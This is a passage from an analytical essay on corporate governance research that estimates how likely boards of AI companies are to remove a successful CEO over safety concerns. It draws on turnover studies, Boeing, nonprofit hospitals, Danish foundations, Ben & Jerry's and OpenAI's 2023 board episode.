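Most of these records can't be used to determine whether boards act on private warnings. Jenter and Lewellen's sample contains only misconduct that later became public, and they start counting departures in the year the misconduct ended. If a board discovered a problem early, replaced the CEO quietly and prevented a scandal, the case would not be in the sample. Gentry and colleagues have no category for accidents, dangerous products or environmental damage, so their published totals don't show how often boards dismiss CEOs after such events.

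Boeing's board waited to dismiss its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg. A 737 MAX airliner crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. The board kept Muilenburg after the first crash, and Boeing's share price reached a record high a few days before the second. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft. The board removed Muilenburg as chairman in October 2019 and replaced him as CEO that December, a week after Boeing announced that it would suspend production of the 737 MAX. The board said it needed to restore confidence in the company.

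By the time Boeing's board removed the CEO, it could justify the decision by pointing to publicized deaths, a grounded plane, angry regulators and mounting losses. Directors who fear an accident that hasn't happened would have none of this evidence. One case can't establish a rule, and cases like Boeing are easy to remember because the harm occurred. But Boeing's directors kept the CEO after the first fatal crash, while the company still looked successful to investors.

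Some evidence suggests that directors use private information. Jenter and Lewellen cite a 2013 study by Cornelli, Kominek and Ljungqvist, which found that "soft" information, meaning impressions that do not appear in the accounts, plays an important part in decisions to fire CEOs. They also cite Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, who read private minutes of board meetings and found forced exits that nobody could have identified from public sources. So boards probably act early more often than the public record suggests. It is unclear whether they do so when the private information is bad but the results are excellent.

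### A rough baseline for five AI companies

These rates give a starting point for estimating how likely a safety-motivated removal is. Take five AI companies and follow them for five years, which makes 25 company-years. If each company has the same yearly chance p of a forced exit, and the exits are independent of one another, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^25.

At the 3.6% annual rate in Gentry and colleagues' data, the five companies would have 0.9 forced exits on average and a 60% chance of at least one. At the 3% to 5% annual rate for listed companies in general, that chance would be between 53% and 72%.

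That is the chance of dismissal for any reason under average conditions. The 791 forced exits in Jenter and Kanaan's appendix allow an estimate of the rate in a boom. Only 61 of them (8%) were at companies that had outperformed in an industry with above-average returns. If about a quarter of all companies were in that position at any time, their CEOs faced about a third of the average risk, or 1.1% a year.

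The 153 dismissals for personal issues amount to a rate of 0.54% a year. Most of them had nothing to do with danger to the public. If we assume that one in five involved dishonesty or rule-breaking serious enough to resemble a safety concern, which may be too high or too low, the rate for those cases is 0.11% a year.

| Event | Yearly chance per company | Expected number in 25 company-years | Chance of at least one |
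|---|---|---|---|
| Forced exit, average conditions | 3.6% | 0.90 | 60% |
| Forced exit, lasting boom | 1.1% | 0.28 | 24% |
| Dismissal for personal issues | 0.54% | 0.13 | 13% |
| Dismissal resembling a safety concern | 0.11% | 0.03 | 3% |

The 3% figure depends heavily on the one-in-five assumption, which is a guess. If 5% of the dismissals for job performance also involved a hidden dispute over safety or honesty, the figure would be about 6%. It would be lower if strong results also protect CEOs from dismissal over such disputes, as they seem to after financial misconduct.

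A slump would change the first two rows much more than the last. In Jenter and Kanaan's appendix, 389 of the 791 forced exits (49%) were at companies that had underperformed in an industry with below-average returns. By the same reasoning as before, CEOs in that position faced a risk of about 7% a year, roughly twice the average. If all five AI companies were in that position, the chance that at least one CEO would be forced out within a year would be about 31%, higher than the chance over five years of boom. But a board that replaced its CEO in a slump would be looking for a successor who could restore growth, which could easily make safety worse.

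The calculation is rough for other reasons too. AI companies depend on the same investors, chip suppliers and public mood, so their CEOs' exits will tend to cluster. This lowers the chance of at least one exit but doesn't change the expected number. Many AI companies are also private, and their founders may hold enough votes to choose the board, in which case the average for listed companies is probably too high for them.

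However, very few of the companies in these datasets had directors whose duty was to put safety above profit. OpenAI's directors had that duty, and they dismissed the CEO while the company was growing rapidly. One dismissal isn't enough to estimate a rate, but it is a reason not to treat 3% as the maximum for companies with this kind of board.

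## How board composition and ownership change the odds

Boards force out an average of three to five CEOs per 100 companies each year. That average includes boards packed with the CEO's subordinates and boards on which the CEO is the only insider, as well as CEOs who own almost no stock and CEOs who control most of the votes. Estimating the odds at a particular AI company requires knowing how much these differences matter.

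### Outside directors

Subordinates rarely fire their boss, so reformers have long pushed companies to fill their boards with outsiders. In the classic test of whether this works, *Outside directors and CEO turnover*, Weisbach (1988) compared companies where outsiders, defined much like independent directors, held more than 60% of board seats with companies where they held less than 40%. Bad results raised the chance of a CEO's exit more at the outsider-dominated companies, according to a summary by Guo and Masulis (2019) in *Board Structure and Monitoring*.

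CEOs in that era had very secure jobs, though. Weisbach studied 367 companies on the New York Stock Exchange between 1973 and 1983. *Internal Control Mechanisms and Forced CEO Turnover* (Jagannathan, 1996) reports that in the tenth with the worst returns, the estimated chance that the CEO would leave was only 6.1%. The median share in that group trailed the market by 33%.

Jenter and Lewellen found a far larger gap between strong and weak boards in a 2010 draft of their paper, which covered 3,232 CEOs. They gave a board one point each if it was smaller than average (about nine members), if its non-executive directors owned more than the average of 1% of the shares, and if executives did not hold most of the seats. They counted boards with all three points as strong and boards with one or none as weak. Among CEOs whose stock returns were in the bottom fifth, 83% of those with strong boards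 left within five years, compared with 49% of those with weak boards.

The gap in five-year departure rates between the worst- and best-performing CEOs was 73 percentage points under strong boards and 30 under weak ones. By subtraction, about 10% of the best performers left under strong boards, compared with about 19% under weak ones. The worst performers left much more often under strong boards. Companies with strong boards were smaller and less likely to pay dividends, so perhaps their CEOs were further from retirement. The 10% figure is discouraging for anyone hoping that a vigilant board will dismiss the head of a booming AI company. Jenter and Lewellen left the comparison between strong and weak boards out of the 2020 version, and they acknowledged in the draft that a weaker link between results and departures might be the right policy for some companies.

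Some boards act earlier than others. Jagannathan studied 94 forced departures and separated those that followed a crisis in the company's product market or share price from those that did not. Boards were more likely to act before a crisis if they had more independent outsiders, if those directors owned more of the stock, and if the CEO owned less stock and was not also the chair. This is about as close as the research comes to testing whether a board will act before the damage is obvious. But Jagannathan looked only at CEOs who lost their jobs, so the results don't show which boards are more likely to fire a CEO at all.

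The pattern may not hold outside the US. In *Corporate Governance and CEO Turnover Decisions*, Dimopoulos and Wagner (2016) followed 723 British and 309 German companies from 1995 to 2005. CEOs in both countries were more likely to leave after poor results, but no feature of the board or the shareholders made that link stronger. They got the same result with several definitions of an outsider. An earlier explanation for the British results is that US directors have much heavier legal duties to shareholders.

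They also found that companies with small, outsider-dominated boards changed CEOs more often than companies with large, insider-dominated ones, regardless of how the company had performed. If that holds more widely, outside directors make a CEO's job less secure even when the company is doing well, whereas Jenter and Lewellen's strong boards appear to make it more secure. Neither pair of researchers was looking for dismissals of successful CEOs, and their totals include ordinary retirements, so the conflict remains unresolved.

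### Directors who joined after the chief executive

A director can meet every formal test of independence and still owe the seat to the CEO. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, proposed a simple measure of this:

co-option = (directors who joined after the CEO took office) / (all directors).

At S&P 1500 companies from 1996 to 2010, an average of 47% of directors had joined the board after the CEO took office. Independent directors who were already on the board when the CEO arrived held 35% of the seats.

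Coles and colleagues found that an increase of one standard deviation in co-option cut the sensitivity of CEO turnover to performance by about two-thirds. Once they accounted for co-option, the ordinary measure of board independence explained very little. Independent directors who joined after the CEO were associated with weak monitoring, much as co-opted directors in general were. Those who were on the board before the CEO, and so usually took part in the hiring, were associated with stronger monitoring.

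Co-option rises with a CEO's time in office, because more of the board will have joined since the CEO took over. This could distort the results, since CEOs who last ten years may simply be good at the job. Coles and colleagues therefore used only the part of co-option that tenure does not predict, and the results were similar. They also weighted each director by years of service, since longer-serving directors presumably have more influence, and again found similar results. Suppose five of nine directors joined after the CEO and have served one, two, three, four and five years, while the other four have each served ten. Co-option is 5/9, or 0.56, without weighting and 15/55, or 0.27, with it.

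However, their test for a forced exit is cruder than Parrino's rules, because they count any CEO who left before age 60 as forced out, even one who quit for a better job.

A board that mixes long-serving and newer directors may be more likely to remove a CEO for poor performance. *Director Tenure Diversity and Board Monitoring Effectiveness (2018)* reports that CEO turnover was more sensitive to performance at companies whose directors varied widely in how long they had served.

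The measure can mislead when applied to AI companies. A founder who has been CEO from the start will have a co-option score close to 1, since nearly every director joined later. But a venture investor who demanded a seat in return for $100 million hardly owes it to the founder, and neither does a director appointed by an independent trust. The measure uses a director's arrival date as a proxy for who chose them, so for companies with unusual boards it is better to check who chose each director.

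### Why these comparisons can mislead

In Hermalin and Weisbach's model, a CEO who succeeds gets both a friendlier board and a safer job, so the two can occur together even if the board does nothing to protect the CEO. Real boards seem to change this way. In *CEO-Board Dynamics*, Graham, Kim and Leary used records from 1920 to 2011 and found that boards become more independent when the CEO changes and less independent over the CEO's tenure, especially after strong results. The effect of tenure was small, though, compared with most boards' tendency to stay the same from year to year.

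Directors also choose which boards to join, and Guo and Masulis point out that people who care about their reputation as watchdogs may prefer boards that already monitor closely. Independent directors would then be common on strict boards even if they did not cause the strictness.

A forced exit can also lead to a more independent board. In Jagannathan's sample, boards generally had a higher share of independent outsiders after a forced exit than before it. Measuring those boards a year late would make it look as if independent boards had fired their CEOs, when the increase in independence came after the firings.

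Statistical controls help only with differences that researchers can measure. Coles and colleagues compared each company with itself over time, which accounts for the company's lasting traits but not for changes such as a run of good results that both strengthens the CEO and reshapes the board. Researchers needed a change in boards that nobody at the company had chosen.

### When the stock exchanges changed the rules

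After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, US regulators approved new rules in 2003 for companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq. The rules required independent directors to make up a majority of the board and fill every seat on the audit, pay and nominating committees. The nominating committee proposes candidates for the board, so a CEO who sits on it helps choose the people who will judge the CEO. Companies had to comply in 2004 or 2005.

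Many companies already met the rules, and Guo and Masulis used them as a comparison group. Let s be the extra chance of a forced exit when a company's performance falls from the 75th percentile to the 25th. Their estimate of the effect of a rule is

(s after − s before, at companies that had to change) − (s after − s before, at companies that already complied).

The second bracket removes anything that affected all companies at the time, such as public anger about the scandals. Guo and Masulis started with data on 1,231 companies from 1996 to 2009. They matched companies by industry and by how likely they had been to break each rule.

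| Rule | s before, at companies that had to change | Extra rise in s after the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of independent directors | 1.5 points | 2.4 points |
| Fully independent nominating committee | 1.7 points | 2.0 points |

These figures measure performance by stock returns, but measuring it by profits gives similar increases. If nothing changed at the comparison companies, the first row means that the same fall in performance raised the chance of a firing by 1.5 percentage points before the change and 3.9 points after it. That is a large relative increase, but it amounts to about one extra firing a year for every 40 companies whose performance falls that far.

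Several details suggest that the effect was causal. It was larger at companies whose boards had been furthest from an independent majority and at those where the CEO had sat on the nominating committee. The new rules for audit and pay committees had no significant effect, as one would expect of committees that have little to do with hiring and firing the CEO. The nominating committee mattered even at companies whose boards already had an independent majority. Before the reforms, 95% of companies without an independent majority also lacked an independent nominating committee, so the effect that older studies such as Weisbach's attributed to outside directors may have come partly from who had picked them.

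Coles and colleagues interpret the same episode in nearly the opposite way. Companies that lacked an independent majority got one by appointing new directors, all of whom arrived after the CEO. The rules therefore raised co-option as well as independence. When Coles and colleagues used the rules to isolate the effect of co-option, their results broadly matched their main finding that co-option weakens oversight.

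The same appointments are unlikely to have made boards both stricter and more lenient. The two teams define a forced exit differently, which may explain some of the conflict. Guo and Masulis have the better evidence on the rules' overall effect, because they separated the board rule from the committee rule and matched the companies. But their results also fit Coles and colleagues' underlying idea, since taking the CEO out of the selection process made directors tougher. The safest conclusion is that independence works best when the CEO has no part in choosing the directors.

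This evidence has two limits when applied to AI companies. The experiment measured only reactions to poor results, so it cannot show whether the new directors would have fired a successful CEO for another reason. The rules also exempt all unlisted companies and those in which one person or group holds most of the votes. Guo and Masulis's findings held when they dropped the companies that still did not comply in 2005, many of which were probably exempt. The evidence is therefore about companies where no single owner could overrule the board.

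### Protecting the board or protecting the chief executive

The measure of strictness used so far, how strongly a board reacts to bad results, may be the wrong test. If bad luck caused the results, firing the CEO is a mistake, and shareholders who blame the CEO may have pushed the board into it.

*Governance and CEO Turnover* (Fisman, Khurana and colleagues, 2014) splits the personal cost of a dismissal, k in the earlier rule, into two parts. Directors bear a cost C when they fire the CEO and a cost S when they go against what shareholders believe is right. Raising C protects the CEO from the board, while lowering S protects the board from shareholders. Scholars had tended to call both kinds of protection "entrenchment" and treat both as bad.

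Take a CEO of quality q, measured against an average candidate at zero, and let C = 20 and S = 10. A board that can ignore its shareholders fires the CEO when q is below −20. A board that can't ignore them has two thresholds:

- If shareholders admire the CEO, a firing costs the directors C + S, so they act only when q is below −30.
- If shareholders want the CEO out, keeping the CEO costs S, so they act when q is below −10.

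A lucky CEO at −25 keeps the job, while an unlucky one at −15 loses it. Listening to shareholders leads the board to better decisions if they judge CEOs well, but to worse ones if they confuse luck with skill.

Fisman and colleagues used an index of 24 provisions that protect companies from takeovers. Many of these provisions also limit shareholders' power over the board, for example by making it hard to call a meeting or vote directors out. They counted 1,304 CEO firings at S&P 1500 companies between 1994 and 2007. A ten-point rise in the index, roughly the difference between the least and most protected companies, was associated with 40% lower odds of a CEO being fired in the first five years on the job. After five years, the index made no significant difference.

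Compared with less protected boards, Fisman and colleagues found, protected boards fired CEOs whose companies had been performing better, and the CEOs they kept went on to do better. This suggests that protected boards weren't firing fewer CEOs simply because bad ones were surviving. If bad CEOs had been surviving, those who were fired should have had terrible records, and those who stayed should have done badly afterwards. The advantage of protection was largest at companies with many independent directors or a new CEO, where C was probably low.

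These are correlations, and some are fragile. Fisman and colleagues found that profits recovered more after protected boards fired a CEO, but this supporting result disappeared when they compared companies only with others in the same industry and year. They also accept that takeover defenses harm companies on average. But theirs is some of the only evidence that boards with less to fear from shareholders will dismiss a CEO whose results are decent.

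Directors whom shareholders cannot punish need less concern for outsiders to remove a CEO over safety. In the earlier example of a profitable CEO and a worrying private warning, directors who stood to lose 83 personally dismissed the CEO only if they gave outsiders' losses at least 48% of the weight they gave the company's own. If 40 of that 83 came from fear of shareholders, removing that fear would lower the threshold to 35%. In a boom, shareholders are likely to admire the CEO, so fear of shareholders would discourage dismissal.

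The evidence on election timing is similar. Benefits Canada described research in which the sensitivity of CEO turnover to performance was 23% higher for each year closer directors were to their next election. Directors who will soon need votes pay more attention to the results that voters care about, which protects a CEO whose results are superb.

### Founders

Founders are unusually secure only when results are good, according to estimates Jenter and Lewellen made after their 2010 draft. Scholars have usually regarded founders as entrenched, and several older studies cited in that draft found that CEOs left less often if they had founded the company or owned a large part of it.

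| Estimated departures per 100 CEOs a year | Founders | Other CEOs |
|---|---|---|
| All departures | 11.1 | 12.9 |
| Performance-induced | 7.9 | 6.9 |
| Unrelated to performance | 3.4 | 6.3 |
| Forced, under Parrino's rules | 2.5 | 3.1 |

The difference is statistically significant for departures unrelated to performance but not for performance-induced ones, so the two views conflict less than they seem to. Jenter and Lewellen call entrenchment "limited" because boards will replace founders who underperform. That is fair, but it doesn't help a board that wants to remove a founder who is performing very well.

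Jenter and Lewellen's evidence on founders has limits. They counted as a founder whoever was CEO when the company first appeared in the standard databases of share prices and accounts. That definition includes a manager hired shortly before the company listed its shares and excludes a real founder who had already stepped down as CEO. Performance-induced departures also include CEOs who quit without being forced out, which a founder with a fortune in stock can afford to do. Most importantly, they did not separate founders who could outvote all other shareholders from founders who owned 5% of the company.

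### Control shares

The arithmetic of control shares is simple. If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, a founder who owns a fraction x of all the shares has

10x / (10x + 1 − x)

of the votes. That passes one half when x is just over 9%. A founder with a tenth of the company can then elect the whole board, if the charter lets all shares vote together for directors, and can replace any who rebel.

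No study described here measures how often founders who control the vote are forced out, and a reliable estimate may be impossible. Such a founder has to agree to leave, even if only after persuasion, so any departure will tend to look voluntary. Jagannathan's finding that boards act sooner when the CEO owns less stock fits the expectation that ownership protects CEOs, but owning more stock protects a CEO much less than controlling the election of directors.

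Companies often defend control shares as a way to protect long-term plans from impatient investors. Fisman and colleagues note that Google made this argument for its share classes, and that Facebook also went public with extra votes for insiders. In their terms, such shares lower S, the pressure from outside investors. But when the founder is also the CEO, they greatly raise C, because the directors would be firing someone who can fire them. A mission board that elects some of the directors could lower S without raising C, provided the CEO does not choose its members.

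### Start-ups whose investors hold the votes

Boards replace successful leaders mainly at venture-backed start-ups, where control of the board shifts as the company raises money. Ewens and Malenko found that founders typically control the board at first. After the second round of financing, independent directors join the median board and hold the tie-breaking vote. Later, the venture investors take control.

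Investors use that control to replace founders. In *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, Ewens and Marx (2017) found that about 15% of 11,929 start-ups founded between 1995 and 2008 replaced at least one founder. That figure includes founders who stepped aside willingly, and almost 40% of the replaced founders appear to have stayed at the company in another role. In a related paper on 7,242 executive departures and arrivals, Ewens and Marx found that changes tended to follow poor performance or coincide with good times for selling companies. Investors' response to these signals depended on the strength of their board position.

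Noam Wasserman, who studies founders, has suggested that investors also replace founders of fast-growing companies because they doubt that the founder can run something much larger. Chen and Thompson (2021), in *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder-CEOs*, studied 4,172 Danish start-ups and found replacement most common among the worst and best performers, which fits this idea. They also report that founders of venture-backed companies tend to be replaced sooner when they succeed quickly, but warn that such companies are a tiny and unrepresentative share of new businesses.

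Investors replacing a successful founder is the clearest exception to the rule that success protects the CEO, and it depends on who holds the votes. The investors had both the power to replace the founder and a financial reason to do it. A board removing a CEO over safety would have the power but not the financial reason. If anything, the investors' financial interests would favor keeping the CEO.

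Replacing a founder can be good for the company. Start-ups that replaced a founder were less likely to reach a stock-market listing or a sale, but this may be because struggling companies replace founders more often. To separate the effect of replacement from the effect of struggling, Ewens and Marx used changes in 14 US states' laws on non-compete agreements, which stop employees from joining a rival. Where a state made these agreements easier to enforce, investors had more trouble hiring experienced executives and replaced fewer founders, for reasons unrelated to how a start-up was doing. Looking only at differences in replacement caused by these legal changes, they found that replacing a founder raised the chance of a listing or an attractive sale. The benefit appeared to be larger when the founder left the company altogether.

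A removal may not last if the founder stays on as a scientist or director, because the founder is available to return if the new leader struggles, and employees who opposed the change can rally around them. If the founder leaves, employees may leave too. Kim and Kim (2026), in *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention*, found that founders have a stronger effect on whether employees stay in older and larger start-ups, and that a founder's departure matters more to employees who had worked alongside the founder for longer. An AI company's founder is therefore probably harder to replace once the company has thousands of staff.

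Founders know this and bargain for control in advance. Wasserman's *The throne vs. the kingdom* found, in data on 6,130 American start-ups, that companies were significantly less valuable when their founders still controlled the board or held the CEO's post. Wasserman's explanation is that a start-up needs outside resources to grow, and founders give up control to get them. Founders can take the money and keep the votes, however, when investors are competing to get in. Without that competition, Wasserman's explanation implies that the founders of AI companies should have lost control early, because their companies need more capital than almost any start-up in history. A boom therefore protects founders both by producing good results and by improving the terms on which they raise money.

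### Strength of the evidence by feature

The effects in the table below cannot be added together, because small boards, outside directors and independent nominations tend to occur in the same companies. The evidence for the first four rows comes mostly from companies where the CEO could not outvote the other shareholders. The first three rows concern how boards react to poor results.

| Feature | Effect on removal | Strength of the design | Do AI companies have it? |
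|---|---|---|---|
| Independent majority on the board | Adds 2.4 points to the rise in forced exits when results fall | Good: Guo and Masulis used a rule change, though Dimopoulos and Wagner found no such effect in Britain | Listed ones must, unless one holder or group has most of the votes |
| Nominating committee without the CEO | Adds 2.0 points to the same rise | Good: Guo and Masulis used the same rule change | As above; private companies can choose |
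| Many directors who joined after the CEO | Cuts the reaction to poor results by two-thirds per standard deviation | Moderate: Coles and colleagues compared companies with themselves over time | Almost always, under a long-serving founder |
| Board protected from shareholders | 40% lower odds of firing a newer CEO, but more willingness to fire one with decent results | Weak to moderate: Fisman and colleagues report correlations | Some, through mission boards |
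| Founder as CEO | Little difference after poor results; about half as many departures unrelated to results | Weak to moderate: Jenter and Lewellen used a rough test for founders | Common |
| Founder with most of the votes | Removal needs the founder's consent | Follows from voting rules; no good statistics | Some |
| Investors control the board | Founders replaced after failure and sometimes after rapid success | Moderate on frequency; good on the effects, which Ewens and Marx estimated from changes in state law | Varies with the founder's bargaining power |

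## Boards that put a mission above investors

Even the best-protected boards in those comparisons ultimately answered to shareholders. A mission board can overrule investors, which should lower k, the personal downside to its members of firing a CEO whom investors admire. But this power does not raise λ, the weight members give to harm outside the company.

Very few companies have boards that put a mission above investors, but many other organizations are run by people who answer to no investor. Researchers have studied turnover among top executives at two such groups, American nonprofit hospitals and companies owned by Danish foundations.

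### Nonprofit hospitals

A nonprofit hospital has no shareholders and must keep any profit. Its directors usually choose their own successors. Its mission, treating patients well and caring for people who cannot pay, is much easier to measure than AI safety. If directors with a public mission dismiss CEOs who fail at it, hospital records should show those dismissals following poor performance on the mission.

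Studies of nonprofit hospitals mostly show CEOs leaving when financial performance is poor. Brickley and Van Horn (2002), in *Managerial Incentives in Nonprofit Organizations*, found that in a large sample of these hospitals from the early 1990s, CEOs were more likely to leave when the return on assets (profit relative to the value of what the hospital owns) was low. This link appeared stronger than at for-profit hospitals and other companies. They found no evidence that hospitals gave their CEOs explicit incentives to do charitable work. Bertrand, Hallock and Arnould (2005), in *Does Managed Care Change the Management of Nonprofit Hospitals?*, followed about 1,500 nonprofit hospitals from 1992 to 1996. As health maintenance organizations (insurers that control costs tightly) spread and put hospitals under financial pressure, more top executives left, mainly at the less profitable hospitals.

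*Hospital Governance, Performance Objectives, and Organizational Form* (Eldenburg, Hermalin and colleagues, 2001; later version published in 2004) found that CEO turnover in Californian hospitals was higher where financial performance was poor, where administrative costs were high, and where the hospital provided a lot of uncompensated care, meaning treatment that nobody pays for. The last result is the opposite of what we would expect if boards removed CEOs for neglecting a mission to treat the poor. Turnover among directors, however, was higher where uncompensated care was low. Uncompensated care includes unpaid bills as well as charity, so a high figure may also be a sign of bad management. The sample mixed nonprofit, for-profit and government hospitals, and the effects varied among them.

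The most recent evidence covers 2,003 nonprofit hospitals between 2000 and 2018. In *Control Without Ownership*, Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios (2025) compared each hospital's finances with several measures of its mission: charity care, the share of patients on Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes), patient satisfaction, readmissions, and deaths within 30 days of treatment for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. CEO pay rose and fell with the hospital's finances but was unrelated to quality of care or charity care, and the results for CEO turnover were similar. Unlike Brickley and Van Horn, they found turnover less sensitive to performance than at for-profit hospitals, but the two teams agree on the mission measures.

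Hospital directors can see death rates adjusted for how ill the patients were, yet those rates had no detectable effect on whether the CEO stayed. This is discouraging for anyone counting on a mission board to act on safety. Directors of an AI company have no comparable figure and would have to act on warnings and forecasts.

Hospital boards may have good reasons for this. A CEO who can lose the job over one published number may neglect whatever that number doesn't measure. Nonprofit hospitals also scored better than for-profit ones on every quality measure that Lewellen and colleagues used, so they may serve their mission by hiring the right people and forgoing some profit, without firing anyone. And CEO turnover includes ordinary retirements, which could hide a few dismissals over bad care.

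Still, these boards look poorly equipped to confront a CEO. Large nonprofit hospital systems averaged 19.8 directors, compared with 9.0 at for-profit systems. The median outside director of a for-profit system earned about $270,000 a year and held about $594,000 of its stock, while nonprofit directors typically earned nothing. Only 39% of the nonprofit directors with no other tie to the system had worked in healthcare, compared with 61% at for-profit systems. A mission board could avoid all three weaknesses by being small, paid and expert, without giving its members shares.

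### Companies owned by foundations

In Denmark, nonprofit foundations control a quarter of the 100 largest companies, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk. According to Hansmann and Thomsen (2018), the foundations' boards appoint their own members, whose pay does not depend on the company's profits and whom no outsider can remove.

*The Governance of Industrial Foundations* (Børsting, Kuhn and colleagues, 2014) compared foundation-owned companies with other Danish companies that had at least 20 employees. Its data cover executand director departures from 2003 to 2011. Most of the companies had only one executive. The exits per 100 people in the table come from dividing the average number of exits by the average number of posts.

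| | Foundation-owned | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly observations | 2,443 | 46,208 |
| Median number of employees | 104 | 47 |
| Years in which an executive left | 15% | 11% |
| Executive exits per 100 executives a year | 11.5 | 10.5 |
| Years in which a director left | 36% | 27% |
| Director exits per 100 directors a year | 10.7 | 10.2 |
| Executives in post for at least 12 years (2011) | 48% | 42% |
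| Directors in post for at least 12 years (2011) | 50% | 41% |

Børsting and colleagues conclude that, other things equal, both executives and directors leave foundation-owned companies less often. Without those adjustments, these companies lose executives more often, but they are bigger and have more executives to lose, and the difference nearly disappears when exits are counted per person. In years when they made a loss, they were more likely to replace directors but not executives. In *Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018), the same four researchers again found that foundation-owned companies replace managers less frequently, and also that they borrow less and survive longer.

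Freedom from investors therefore seems to make a chief executive safer. That fits the evidence on takeover defenses, where protected boards fired fewer CEOs in their first five years. This freedom does not seem to ruin the companies either. The 110 foundation-owned companies that Hansmann and Thomsen studied performed strongly. In an earlier version of that work, the two researchers found that companies did better when there was more distance between the foundation's managers and the company's.

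However, the comparison with AI companies is loose, because a Danish foundation usually aims above all to preserve the company it owns. Its directors therefore have no reason to dismiss a CEO whose company is thriving, whereas a safety board has to be willing to harm the company for the sake of people outside it.

### Ben & Jerry's

The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's had a board with that kind of mandate for 25 years. Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the company in Vermont in 1978 and had it pursue progressive causes as well as profit. By 1999 its shares had lost nearly half their peak value, and in 2000 the consumer-goods group Unilever bought the company. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) uses contracts, court filings and press reports to reconstruct what followed.

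To secure the deal, Unilever agreed to an independent board with 11 seats. Unilever filled two of them, one with Ben & Jerry's CEO. The other nine directors chose their own successors, and only a majority of the nine could remove one of them. The board had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand, and it could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand. Unilever kept control of finances and operations, and the power to appoint the CEO after consulting one or two directors in good faith. So the board could overrule Unilever on questions of mission, but it could not choose or dismiss the CEO.

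For two decades the two sides settled their disputes in private. In 2008, for example, the CEO proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The board objected that this would devastate the local economy, and according to the board, Unilever backed down.

The conflict became public over Israel. In July 2020 the board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, told management to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements. A year later, over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the license of Avi Zinger, who had made and sold its ice cream in Israel since the late 1980s. The board had the authority to take a position, but the staff who ran the website reported to the CEO. Against the board's wishes, the CEO added a promise to the announcement that the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board disowned the promise in a statement to NBC.

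At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Unilever quickly lost almost $10 billion in market value, though it also reported disappointing results around then. In June 2022, Unilever settled a lawsuit from Zinger by giving him permanent rights to make and sell the ice cream in Israel and the settlements under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The board sued Unilever a few days later. The two sides settled that December, with Unilever promising money for human rights groups and purchases from Palestinian almond growers. They were back in court in 2024 over whether Unilever had kept its promises.

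In March 2025 Unilever removed Ben & Jerry's CEO, David Stever, over the independent board's objection. Ben & Jerry's accused Unilever of dismissing him for supporting the brand's political activism (Gioino, 2026, in *Harvard Law*, reporting for *Fortune*). Unilever had "informed" the board of the change, which is less than the consultation the contract required for appointing a CEO. Greenfield later quit in protest. This was the only forced exit of a Ben & Jerry's CEO in the dispute, and it was the reverse of a safety-motivated removal because the owner pushed out a CEO who, by the board's account, had been too loyal to the mission.

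The board did not last much longer. Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, at the end of 2025. Under the original terms, only the directors could remove a director, but Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit directors to nine years, counting years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. Within weeks, the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the owner's two appointees. The former directors have asked a court to let them challenge the changes.

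### Doing too much or too little

Fried and Reiter draw a general warning from this history about "self-appointed mission guardians", their term for members of a mission board who pick their own successors. Ordinary directors have pay tied to the share price and answer to investors who can replace them. Neither check applies to guardians, because "benefit humanity" is too open-ended a goal to tie a bonus to and nobody can replace guardians who pursue it badly. They may therefore misjudge what the mission requires or how much power they have, and end up both harming investors and defeating their own purpose, an outcome Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

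Fried and Reiter give two examples of boards whose attempts to protect a mission backfired. Ben & Jerry's directors wanted to stop sales of the ice cream in Israeli settlements, but the licensee ended up with permanent rights to sell it there. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, apparently in part over safety, but he was back within days, most of the directors left, and several safety-minded researchers later left too. Fried and Reiter think an investor override like Anthropic's makes such failures less likely, because trustees who can lose their powers will be more careful. They expect few companies to choose mission guardians without an investor override. Gioino adds that Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, two prominent researchers who left OpenAI to start companies, did not give those companies guardians.

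Fried and Reiter also doubt that guardians at one or two companies would do much good, even if they acted wisely. If a board stops a dangerous but profitable project, a rival can take it up, and the engineers may leave to build it elsewhere. Removing the CEO would then prevent less harm, so H in the dismissal rule would be smaller.

Most critics have the opposite worry, that mission boards will end up putting profit first. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales named this process "amoral drift". In their model, a bidder offers to buy a listed company, planning to raise its profits by making it "dirty", for instance by polluting more. Many shareholders would prefer a clean company, but each has too few votes to feel responsible for the outcome, so they sell. The directors expect this and make the company dirty themselves to keep control.

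An AI company that has not listed its shares faces little risk of that kind of takeover. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that the pressure comes instead from "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who own a stake in the company's future profits and whom the company cannot do without. Start-ups pay them in equity because they are short of cash. A charter can limit ordinary shareholders' power to vote or sue, but it cannot stop researchers from resigning together or a supplier from cutting off computing power.

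A board that dismisses a CEO can be asking employees to risk more money than most of them will ever earn in salary. An employee share sale in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier, so stock worth $1 million at the old price was worth about $2.8 million at the new one. While Altman was out of the job, some outside investors considered marking their OpenAI stock down to zero.

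The law does little to counteract this. Anthropic's trust agreement reportedly allows the company and large, long-standing stockholders to sue the trustees. They might well sue over damage to the company, but probably not over a decision to allow something profitable and unsafe. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter considers paying employees in stock that depends on meeting safety goals, but warns that safety is hard to measure and that the harm may appear long after the stock has paid out.

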